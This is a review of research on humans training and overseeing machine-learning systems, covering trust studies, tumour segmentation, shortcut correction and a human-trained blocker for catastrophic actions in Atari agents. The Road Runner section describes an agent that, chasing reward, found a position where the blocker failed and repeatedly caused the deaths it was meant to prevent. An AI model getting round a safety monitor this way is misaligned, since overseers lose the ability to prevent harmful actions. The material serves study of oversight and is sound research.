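In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested how correcting a model affects people's trust in it. They showed 153 crowdworkers 90 images in three rounds, with boxes supposedly drawn by a face detector. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with 18 errors that stayed the same whatever the participant did. One group only marked each image as right or wrong. The other also corrected the boxes and believed that the system was learning from the corrections between rounds. Within each group, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

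The people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when it was improving. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in the estimates and 5% in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the effort of correcting an error makes it more memorable. However, only the group that made corrections thought the system was learning, so that belief may also have contributed to the effect.

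Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated the two by adding the missing combinations. The new analysis covered 107 people, some from the first study, and the system was always 80% accurate. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Correcting the boxes made people judge the system's change over time more harshly, but it had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy just missed the usual threshold for significance. The abstract reports lower trust and lower accuracy estimates, which is more than these results support.

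Two further experiments in the same paper used a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. It too was 80% accurate throughout. The 144 crowdworkers in one experiment and the 94 students in the other thought it had improved, including those who had given it no feedback. Changing the order of the passages didn't remove the illusion. With the face detector, by contrast, people thought the system had got worse, although it hadn't changed.

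A teacher's sense of progress is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved. The participants in 2020 could tell the difference between a system that rose from 70% to 90% and one that stayed the same, but most of the changes that matter in a safety-critical system would be far smaller.

Misplaced distrust can be dangerous too. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they did not trust, and accidents increased. An air traffic controller might reject good advice from a model whose mistakes she remembers correcting.

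People make the opposite mistake, accepting too much, when they check labels that a model has already filled in. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who reviewed AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. They tended weakly to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected, though over half of the participants had not answered the survey on attitudes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of a subjective labelling task, crowdworkers moved towards a language model's suggestions. The researchers leave open whether domain experts would do the same.

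If they do, checking a model against labels people made while looking at its output will overstate its accuracy. The warehouse engineer could guard against this by labelling some frames before she sees the model's boxes. She would also be more likely to find the person behind the pallet, because she would have to search the whole picture.

### What better interfaces can fix

Many of these problems depend on what the software displays, so a different design might reduce them. Dudley and Kristensson propose six principles for interfaces. An interface should state the goal and limits of the task and help users understand how uncertain the model is. It should try to capture what users intend rather than take every action literally. It should also present data so that they can absorb it quickly, offer rich ways to correct the model, and keep them engaged.

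The evidence for some of these is fairly good. The CueFlik overviews, a way of presenting data, led to better models with no more labelling. Structured labelling, a richer form of correction, made people more consistent. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010), in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, found that people readily went back and revised their work when they could examine several possible models. This may help when people train past the best version, because a user who can return to an earlier model loses little by continuing.

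Other results are mixed. Dudley and Kristensson cite a speech recognition study in which colouring words by the model's confidence did not improve users' performance. When researchers added a chart of the model's reliability to CueFlik, users began to treat raising the charted reliability as their main objective, so it was no longer independent evidence of the model's quality. The first principle is supported mostly by argument rather than experiments, as Dudley and Kristensson acknowledge when they call for research on how the initial instructions affect users.

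An undo button helps only with damage that the user can see. Stumpf's students were more likely to use theirs when a change had moved many messages to the wrong folders. In the warehouse, a correction that made the camera worse at detecting people on the floor would not change the screen, so the engineer would have no reason to undo it.

### Testing the teacher and the model together

Researchers have trouble measuring how much an interface helps, because the user learns too. They can run two algorithms on the same data, but a user who has already solved a problem can't forget it and try again with a different interface. In the CueFlik study, volunteers received a new set of search results each time, and the researchers varied the order of the interfaces. This design requires many participants, and a project that needs air traffic controllers or surgeons may have only a few.

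*Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) describes a choice between testing the whole system, which leaves the cause of a result unclear, and testing its parts, which removes some of the exchange between person and model. Honeycutt's fake detector, for example, held the model constant so that any difference had to come from the people, but it couldn't show whether their corrections would have improved a real model. Boukhelifa and colleagues also point to research in which a more accurate model led to worse joint decisions because the update conflicted with what users had come to expect, a problem that tests of the new model alone would miss.

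The participants and tasks in these experiments limit what a safety engineer can conclude from them. The experiment with students sorting email shows that a teacher can unintentionally make a model worse, and nothing suggests that this happens only with students. But the size of the effect may be very different among professionals, who know the subject better and have stronger reasons to be careful. This should reduce careless labels and perhaps uncritical acceptance. Experts can still be inconsistent, since the nine people who changed their labels after four weeks were experts, though in machine learning rather than in the subject of the pages.

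People could also perform worse in high-risk work than they did in the laboratory. Honeycutt's participants saw an error in one of every five images and finished in about 15 minutes. Someone reviewing a mature system might see one error in several thousand outputs and do the job for months. Like a safety driver in a self-driving car, she may stop paying close attention when nothing goes wrong. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch under such conditions.

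A project can measure this for its own experts by planting known errors among the outputs they review. If an expert catches all of 60 randomly placed errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on her miss rate for errors of that kind. The planted errors must resemble the real ones, and the project must keep planting them throughout the work. In the photograph collection, each session contained ten attention checks. The worker whose accuracy collapsed failed four of them, but another worker passed the checks overall despite becoming less accurate in the second half of the session.

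## Image analysis by doctors and defence analysts

Doctors and military image analysts know their subject far better than the students and crowdworkers in those experiments, but they often have few examples to teach from. Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, argued that a person in the training loop is most useful under these conditions, because automatic methods need large training sets and medicine often can't supply them. One of his examples is CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes. It affects about 5 people in 100,000, so a hospital serving a million people would have around 50 patients with it.

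A doctor can learn to recognise a pattern from a few cases, partly because she uses what she knows about other diseases. She often can't state the rules she uses, so nobody can program them, but Holzinger suggested that an algorithm could learn them by interacting with her. He also argued that people can shorten searches that would take a computer too long. For instance, how much detail to remove when anonymising patient records depends on what an attacker probably knows already, and someone familiar with the clinic can judge that best.

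These examples are plausible, but they don't show that the method works. In *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021) add that the examples don't amount to a general framework for medicine. Holzinger himself conceded that there was little quantitative evidence for interactive training, and practically none on how a person's input improves an algorithm. He suspected that researchers preferred automatic methods partly because these are easier to evaluate.

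Harvey and Porter (2014) did measure errors in an earlier, non-medical experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *User-Driven Sampling Strategies in Image Exploitation*. They used a painting tool much like Crayons to separate aircraft from tarmac in a picture of a runway. A simple linear classifier trained on randomly chosen pixels mislabelled about 47,000 pixels at best. When an experienced user painted examples, looked at the result and painted again, the errors consistently fell below 10,000, fewer than when the same classifier learned from every pixel in the picture.

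More data made the classifier worse because a linear rule was too simple to fit the whole picture. Harvey and Porter think the user learned where the classifier was weak and chose examples that compensated. A second user, who had no experience with the tool or image analysis, also trained a classifier that beat the one trained on all the data, though by a smaller margin.

The experiment supports Holzinger's view that a person can make up for the limits of an algorithm. But it involved only two users, and it measured errors only on the image they were marking, so it did not test how well the classifier would work on another runway. Harvey and Porter also expected the advantage to shrink with a classifier better suited to the problem, and classifiers have improved a lot since 2014.

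### Outlining a tumour with a few clicks

Before radiotherapy, a doctor has to outline the tumour on a scan so that the beam hits it and spares the tissue around it. Outlining by hand means tracing the tumour on each of the pictures, called slices, that make up the scan. In interactive segmentation, the doctor clicks on the tumour or scribbles across it, and a model draws the outline. If the outline spills into healthy tissue, the doctor places a negative click there to mark the area as outside the tumour, and the model redraws the outline.

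*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns a mark on a single slice into a three-dimensional outline. The doctor can click, scribble, draw a box or loosely circle the target with a lasso. On a fast graphics card, the system redraws a small structure such as a tumour in 0.12 to 0.2 seconds, well within the one-to-three-second limit that Fails and Olsen set for Crayons.

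Training such a model takes far more corrections than doctors could supply, so Isensee and colleagues simulated them. The software compares the model's outline with the correct one and picks one of the wrongly labelled regions at random, with larger regions more likely. If the next correction is a click, it chooses a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) in that region $V$ with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{D(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{z \in V} D(z)^{\alpha}},$$

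where $D(x)$ is the voxel's depth inside the region, on a scale from 0 to 1. Isensee and colleagues use two values of $\alpha$. With the higher one, 8, a voxel at half the maximum depth is $2^8 = 256$ times less likely to receive the click than the deepest voxel. The network then gets the new click, its own previous outline and the earlier marks, each faded by 10% per round, and learns to produce a better outline from them. Some simulated users stick to one kind of mark and others switch.

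These simulated users mostly correct large errors. A real doctor might care more about a small one, such as an outline that just touches the optic nerve, and the model has probably been trained on fewer corrections of small errors.

When a doctor clicks on an image in nnInteractive, the outline changes but the model's parameters do not. This is therefore not interactive machine learning in the strict sense, although it looks just like Crayons on the screen. Keeping the model fixed is safer in one respect, because the hospital uses the same model that the developers tested. But if the model keeps getting one kind of tumour wrong, the doctor has to correct it each time. The hospital could retrain the model on the corrected outlines, but it would then have to test the new model and, in many cases, get it approved.

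### How accurate the outlines are

Researchers usually score an outline by how well it overlaps with a reference outline. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of voxels inside the two outlines, the Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Two outlines of 1,000 voxels each that share 800 score 0.8, and identical outlines score 1.

Isensee and colleagues compared outlines of 12 tumours made using nnInteractive with outlines that a radiation oncology specialist and a resident (a more junior doctor) had drawn by hand. The tumours came from scans used to plan radiotherapy.

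| Outlines compared | Median Dice score |
|---|---|
| Resident and specialist, both by hand | 0.842 |
| Resident by hand and nnInteractive | 0.853 |
| Specialist by hand and nnInteractive | 0.794 |

Outlining a tumour by hand took 635 seconds on average, compared with 179 seconds with nnInteractive, a saving of 72%. The times varied widely between cases, but this is still a large benefit for a busy department.

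The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Isensee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these levels of agreement and concluded that the system performs at expert level. But with only 12 tumours, the test could easily have missed a real drop in agreement with the specialist. The system's developers also ran the study themselves. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, cites a study at several institutions of tumours at five sites in the body, in which nnInteractive had a median Dice score of 0.75, ahead of two competing systems at 0.70 and 0.54.

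The number of corrections matters too, since each one takes the doctor's time. In a benchmark with simulated users, one click and five corrections brought nnInteractive's Dice score above 0.7 across the test datasets. The lasso gave better results than clicks in every round. In another test, on heart scans, experts' scribbles from only three slices gave an average score of 0.84, only slightly below the 0.87 from scribbles on all the slices.

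An outline can have a high Dice score and still contain a dangerous error. Suppose a tumour fills 10,000 voxels, 200 of which form a separate nodule. An outline that is perfect except for missing the nodule scores $2 \times 9{,}800 / 19{,}800$, or 0.99, yet the nodule goes untreated. The doctor saves time partly by not tracing every slice, but she can catch this error only by looking through all of them, including those she has not marked.

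A click also can't convey everything she knows. Radiotherapy usually covers a margin around the visible tumour, which may contain cancer cells that the scan can't show. As *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* points out, guidelines and clinical reasoning determine this wider target, so she can't indicate it just by clicking on the image.

Holzinger's argument needs some revision in light of this system. Isensee and colleagues trained the system on 64,518 scans containing 717,148 labelled objects, and a few clicks are enough only because of that training. The doctor still decides what to outline in a particular patient, which the data can't supply. The system also did well on some material its training had not covered, including knee ligaments. A large model could therefore plausibly help with a rare disease, but these tests don't establish that.

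### Teaching a model what to ignore

A doctor can see whether an outline is wrong, but a diagnosis is harder to check because it can be correct for a bad reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Relabelling the photographs wouldn't fix this, because the labels were already right.

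Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed a remedy called explanatory interactive learning, in which the expert corrects the model's reasons as well as its answers. Stumpf's students had done something similar with words in emails. With images, the software shows the expert the image, the model's answer and a heat map of the regions that most influenced that answer. If the answer is right but the heat map highlights an irrelevant region, the expert marks it.

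Software can use the mark in two ways. The first is to make copies of the picture with the marked region randomised and the label unchanged, so that the region no longer helps to predict the label. Schramowski and colleagues tried this on small pictures of clothing that contained misleading decoy pixels. Accuracy on the test pictures was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training picture and 85% with three. The expert in this test was a program that marked every decoy correctly, so a person would probably do worse.

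The software can instead add a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Schramowski and colleagues use a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}.$$

The first term is the usual one for classifiers:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} c_k\, y_{nk}\log p_{nk}.$$

For picture $n$, $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $c_k$ can make rare classes count for more. Without this weight, a picture adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

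The second term contains the expert's correction:

$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial h_{nd}}\right)^{2}, \qquad s_n = \sum_{k} c_k \log p_{nk}.$$

The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where she has marked region $d$ of the picture as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so unmarked regions add nothing. The derivative measures how much a slight change in $h_{nd}$, the network's internal signal for that region, would change $s_n$, which sums up the model's output for the picture. Squaring the derivative penalises sensitivity in either direction and means that doubling the sensitivity quadruples the penalty. The setting $\lambda_1$ controls how much reasons count relative to answers. Andrew Ross and colleagues, who devised the original penalty in 2017, recommended choosing a value that makes the two terms similar in size.

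The last term, $L_{\text{size}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$, keeps the parameters $\theta_i$ small, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to a classifier that told healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones. The original model scored 99%, but it relied partly on the jelly under the leaves. The corrected model scored 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with a uniform average colour, the original model fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%. The ordinary test score had therefore favoured the model that depended more on the background.

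### Coloured patches on skin images

In a widely used collection of skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, about half the pictures of benign lesions include a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, but none of the pictures of cancer do. A model that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion is therefore always right within this collection. But the model may miss a melanoma that a clinic photographs next to a patch.

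In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained a network to ignore the patches. Their penalty follows the same idea as Schramowski's but measures a region's importance by splitting the network's output into the part due to that region and the rest. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, as it was for the laser spot in Crayons, because 89% of the images are benign.

Rieger and colleagues report two other scores, AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 applies the Dice calculation to whole images, measuring the overlap between the images the model classifies as cancer and the images that show cancer.

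| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Images with patches left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rieger's penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Ross's original penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The new penalty helped only a little. Leaving the images with patches out of training achieved about half the gain. The gap between 0.87 and 0.93 in the top row may not be the effect of the shortcut, because the model trained without patches has almost the same gap. The benign images with patches may just be easier to classify.

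Ross's penalty made the model much worse, but the comparison may be unfair to it because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train that version with different settings and kept them from trying many alternatives. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) got a better result with the penalty in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, which compared six correction methods on skin images. Their model's accuracy was 88.4% before correction and 88.1% after training with Ross's penalty. None of the six methods raised accuracy. Of the other five, four left it between 87.5% and 88.4%, and one lowered it to 80.3%.

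Most of the methods reduced the model's reliance on the patches, although the size of the reduction depends on the technique used to measure it. One method penalised the heat maps produced by a technique called Grad-CAM. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the model's reliance on the patches then fell from 35% to 1% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 64% to 35% when measured with LIME, a technique that the training had not used. An engineer should therefore check a correction with a different technique from the one used in training, much as she would test a classifier on data it has not seen.

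Researchers can test a model more directly by changing the picture. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a 2025 paper, describes a test in which researchers blended patches into ten melanoma images that the models had classified correctly. The patches had the most effect on models trained on the skewed data. They also affected a network trained on general photographs more than one trained on skin images without patches, so a model may already be sensitive to colour before it sees any medical data.

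### Why a penalty can miss the shortcut

The derivative in the loss function measures the effect of a very small change, but a patch is a large one. As an invented example, let $x$ be the strength of a patch, from 0 for none to 1 for fully visible, and suppose that the model's output is

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

Adding a full patch moves the output from 0 to 1, but the slope, $6x(1-x)$, is zero at both ends. If every training image has either no patch or a full one, the penalty is therefore zero and the model appears to ignore patches.

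In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse this weakness mathematically for a simple family of models. They find that the penalty works beyond the training examples only if the model's output changes very smoothly, and forcing this smoothness can make the model less accurate. They propose altering the marked region during training and penalising the alteration that does the most harm. Finding the worst alteration gets harder as the region grows, so combining this method with the original penalty gave the best results.

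Either way, someone has to find the shortcut first, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many remedies have this requirement. Marking the shortcut is also a lot of work, and *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) dismisses marking every skin image pixel by pixel as too expensive. Instead of having doctors mark the images, Rieger and colleagues used a program to look for areas whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin. The program would need a different rule for patients with darker skin.

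Some errors have no location that an expert could mark. Suppose most of the cancer images come from one hospital, whose camera gives pictures a slightly warmer tint. The tint affects every pixel, including those of the lesion. The model can use the tint as a shortcut unless the expert marks the whole picture as irrelevant, which would leave it nothing to learn from. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately limited their comparison to shortcuts that occupy a separate part of the image.

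Rieger and colleagues describe a partial solution for handwritten digits in misleading colours. They penalise the importance a model gives to individual pixels, so that only combinations of pixels count, which favours shape over colour. This makes sense for digits, but dermatologists also use colour as evidence of disease in skin lesions, and a model that ignored it would lose that evidence.

A mask of irrelevant regions also doesn't identify what the model has overlooked. One method in Friedrich's comparison instead rewards attention to the right regions, but its accuracy on the clothing pictures with decoys stayed at 58%. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a model can attend to the right region and still use the shortcut.

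These problems also occur in newer models that handle both text and images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that blue and purple dots drawn on skin affected one such model's assessment. The dots had this effect for patients with darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for patients with lighter skin only when the prompt had no examples. A clinic that only prompts a model can't correct it with a penalty, because the clinic doesn't train the model.

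### The Naval Research Laboratory's loop for analysts

Defence analysts face a version of Holzinger's problem. Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman (2020), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, write in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* that these analysts have few labelled images, partly because defence work can't rely on crowdworkers, and that what they need to find changes with the mission. The paper proposes a cycle in which the analyst confirms or corrects the model's guesses and the model learns from her feedback immediately. When she goes off duty, a slower round of training refines the model on everything she has labelled.

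The main example is GRAIT, a tool for tracing shorelines and other boundaries on aerial or satellite images. It places a few points along the shoreline, and the analyst drags any misplaced ones to the correct position. When she presses a button, the model retrains and the tool places the next few points. In a test on four sets of four images, with no earlier training data, the tool placed 84% of the points correctly.

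Analysts' corrections in GRAIT change the model, unlike a doctor's clicks in nnInteractive. Each analyst may have her own version of the model, so testing one analyst's version gives little information about how a colleague's will perform. GRAIT also treats any point the analyst doesn't move as confirmed. This saves effort, but a misplaced point that she overlooks becomes a training example.

To avoid overloading her, the tool shows only as many points as should contain about two errors. If it estimates that each point has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, for instance, it shows ten. The estimate can be wrong. At Johnson Lake in Washington State, the first three images showed the shoreline in roughly the same place, and the model learned to predict it there. In the fourth image the water had receded, which an analyst could see clearly. Michael and colleagues describe how the tool could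 then place ten points, eight of them wrong, making it quicker for her to draw the shoreline by hand. If the tool shows too few points, she has to work at its pace and may stop paying attention.

### Measuring the analyst's workload

To prevent both problems, Michael and colleagues suggest giving the software information about the analyst's mental state, which they call cognitive feedback. The simplest kind is self-reported. She could press a button to say that the workload is too heavy, too light or about right, or fill in a longer questionnaire after the session. Buttons are easy to add, but her answer may be too crude for a task in which some parts are harder than others, and answering adds to her work.

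The tool could also report the model's reasons. If it reported that the model was relying on the shoreline's past position, she could reply that colour matters more. This is explanatory interactive learning without a mask, and it might correct some of the errors that have no location in the image. The software would have to describe its reasons accurately and act on her reply, which is difficult with a large neural network.

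Implicit feedback comes from the doctor's or analyst's body. Pupils tend to widen under mental effort and narrow with fatigue, and heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity can also indicate workload. Sensors can record these signals continuously without interrupting the user, and the readings don't depend on the user's self-assessment. But researchers usually need controlled experiments for each application to find out what the signals mean. The user's state may also change more quickly in some jobs than in others.

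Modelled feedback replaces measurements with a simulation of how a person thinks and uses the interface. Researchers have used such simulations to test menus and to predict when a smartphone task will overload someone. Michael and colleagues suggest using them when the analyst's state changes too much for implicit feedback, and think the simulations could be combined with questionnaires and sensor data. They don't name a drawback, but a simulation of a typical analyst may not match the person using the system, particularly at the end of a long shift.

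Michael and colleagues proposed all this as a research programme and did not test it. They cite some existing work, including a 2007 study in which a neural network estimated drone operators' workload from physiological signals. But the study of GRAIT had kept the expected number of errors at two throughout and measured where the points landed rather than how the analysts coped. It is unclear whether anyone has since tried the three kinds of feedback in such a tool. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, still list cognitive load among the challenges that affect the use of such systems.

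A trial would need to measure both the errors analysts miss and the effort they report, because an analyst who finds the workload comfortable may still overlook a misplaced point.

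## The Atari experiment in blocking an agent's catastrophic actions

When a GRAIT user drags a misplaced point back to the shoreline, the mistake has usually done no harm yet, because the model has only marked an image. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, which may do harm before anyone can correct them. Researchers call the learning program an agent. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, starts out close to random and shifts towards whatever earns more reward.

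Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn this way without a single catastrophe. They call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

The agents in the Atari experiment were model-free, meaning they did not learn to predict how the world responds to their actions. Such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it, or something similar, and receiving a bad reward. It therefore cannot learn by trial and error to avoid catastrophes without first causing one.

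Saunders and colleagues considered two ways around this. Training in a simulator, as Bonsai did, keeps the mistakes harmless, but they doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks involving humans, which are the most safety-critical tasks. Having the agent first copy a person's demonstrations gives it a safer starting policy, but the copy is never exact, and further trial and error can bring back dangerous actions.

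### From the overseer to the blocker

The scheme puts a human overseer between the agent and its environment. In each state $s$, the agent proposes an action $a$. If the overseer considers it catastrophic, she sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the usual reward. Any other action goes through unchanged. The software records each state, the proposed action, and whether she blocked it.

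Nobody can watch an agent for the 100 million steps that training may take. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues stored each blocked action in an earlier scheme (*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2017), so that a program could block it the next time. That works if the catastrophic actions are few enough to list, but if there are infinitely many, the program has to recognise some that nobody has blocked before. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions.

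A new agent first played an Atari game for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that a researcher could watch every frame and intervene. The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that scores each proposed action. The software blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Because missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, they chose the threshold to avoid misses, accepting some false alarms. The blocker then replaced the researcher, and the game ran at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays in place permanently, even after the agent has learned to play well.

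### Results in the three games

Losing a life in an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers had to decide which outcomes to treat as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Response to a blocked action | Catastrophes without oversight | Catastrophes with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Move up instead | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Same action without firing | Over 10,000 | 0 |
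| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Agent chooses again | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The scheme did not seem to stop the agents from learning. Saunders and colleagues plot the scores rather than give final figures, but they report that the agent mastered Pong and performed impressively in Space Invaders. Across the games, agents in the scheme improved faster and scored much higher than agents that were penalized but not blocked.

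In Road Runner, the scheme cut the death rate by a factor of 50, to one death per 10,000 frames. That still adds up to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames, and the aim was to have none.

The researchers also tried the Pong blocker on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every catastrophe. This is better evidence than a good score on held-out data, because the Pong data contained only 120 labelled catastrophes. Even if the blocker had caught 120 new ones, one could only conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate was below 2.5%.

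### Why penalties alone did not work

An agent that is penalised but not blocked can't achieve zero catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether it would stop after a few by letting a person block catastrophes at first and then switching to penalties alone. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in a whole episode (one play of the game), so an agent was always worse off for causing a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

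The cause in Pong was probably catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on one thing makes it lose something it learned earlier. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains almost no penalties. Updates that improve other parts of its play can then make the forbidden move more likely again, and the agent relearns to avoid that move only by making it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

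To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe with the blocker in place. They compared an agent that was still learning with one whose parameters they had frozen. They also compared the usual policy, which draws each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns, with one that always takes the most probable action.

| Choice of action | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, frozen |
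|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but freezing the parameters reduced the attempts under both policies. This supports freezing a model before release. However, the agent has to be trained first, and penalties alone don't make training safe.

The result in Space Invaders is harder to interpret. The learning software there converted every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might earn afterwards. This may be part of why the agent kept shooting the barriers.

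### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player, who earns points by eating birdseed. On Level 1, running away is enough to survive. But agents often learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than they could on the unfamiliar Level 2. The reward therefore favoured the deaths that the researchers wanted to prevent.

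The first blocker worked well early in training and stopped the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The blocker failed to stop it, presumably because that position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

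Random exploration occasionally produced a death that the blocker missed. The death led to more points, so the agent learned to repeat it, although nothing in its algorithm was designed to deceive the blocker. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. A team that tested the blocker before this point would have found a low death rate, apart from a few brief spikes, and could have wrongly concluded that the blocker was safe.

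The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Even the people who designed the experiment had made mistakes in a small set of labels, so a project with hired labellers should probably plan for such a review from the start.

Correcting labels does not solve the underlying problem that the agent encounters new situations as it learns. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the overseer back for further sessions when this happens, but someone would still have to notice the new situations before they led to a catastrophe.

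### The cost of the overseer's time

The time $C$ that a person spends overseeing the agent is the time per observation, $t_{\text{human}}$, multiplied by the number of observations she labels. Most of these observations are safe, but the blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$. If $\rho$ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, then

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

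In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the training set contained 120 catastrophes. The overseer's total time was therefore $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting 120 examples to teach the blocker one very simple rule would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6$ million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

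The better an agent already behaves, the longer it takes to collect examples of what it must not do. This is a drawback in safety-critical work, where engineers would prefer to start with a well-behaved system.

Oversight also takes longer when catastrophes are rare because the agent has trouble reaching them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing the agent would take at least a year. Judging every frame at the speed of the Pong overseer would take two and a half years. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games of this kind, let alone to more complex environments.

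The paper suggests several ways to reduce the human time required. A person could explain why an action is catastrophic, so that the blocker needs fewer examples, or take a break while the agent is far from danger. But the software that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and the blocker failed to meet that same requirement in Road Runner.

Another remedy is to seek out catastrophes deliberately. In Space Invaders, the agent stayed at the left of the screen after the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, so it rarely came close to shooting the other barriers. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. This is easy in a game, but placing a real vehicle close to pedestrians to collect examples would create the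 danger the scheme is meant to prevent.

### Looking ahead before acting

All three catastrophes in the experiment were locally avoidable, meaning that the agent could prevent them by taking the right action just beforehand. Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In such cases, an overseer or blocker that judges only the next action would intervene too late.

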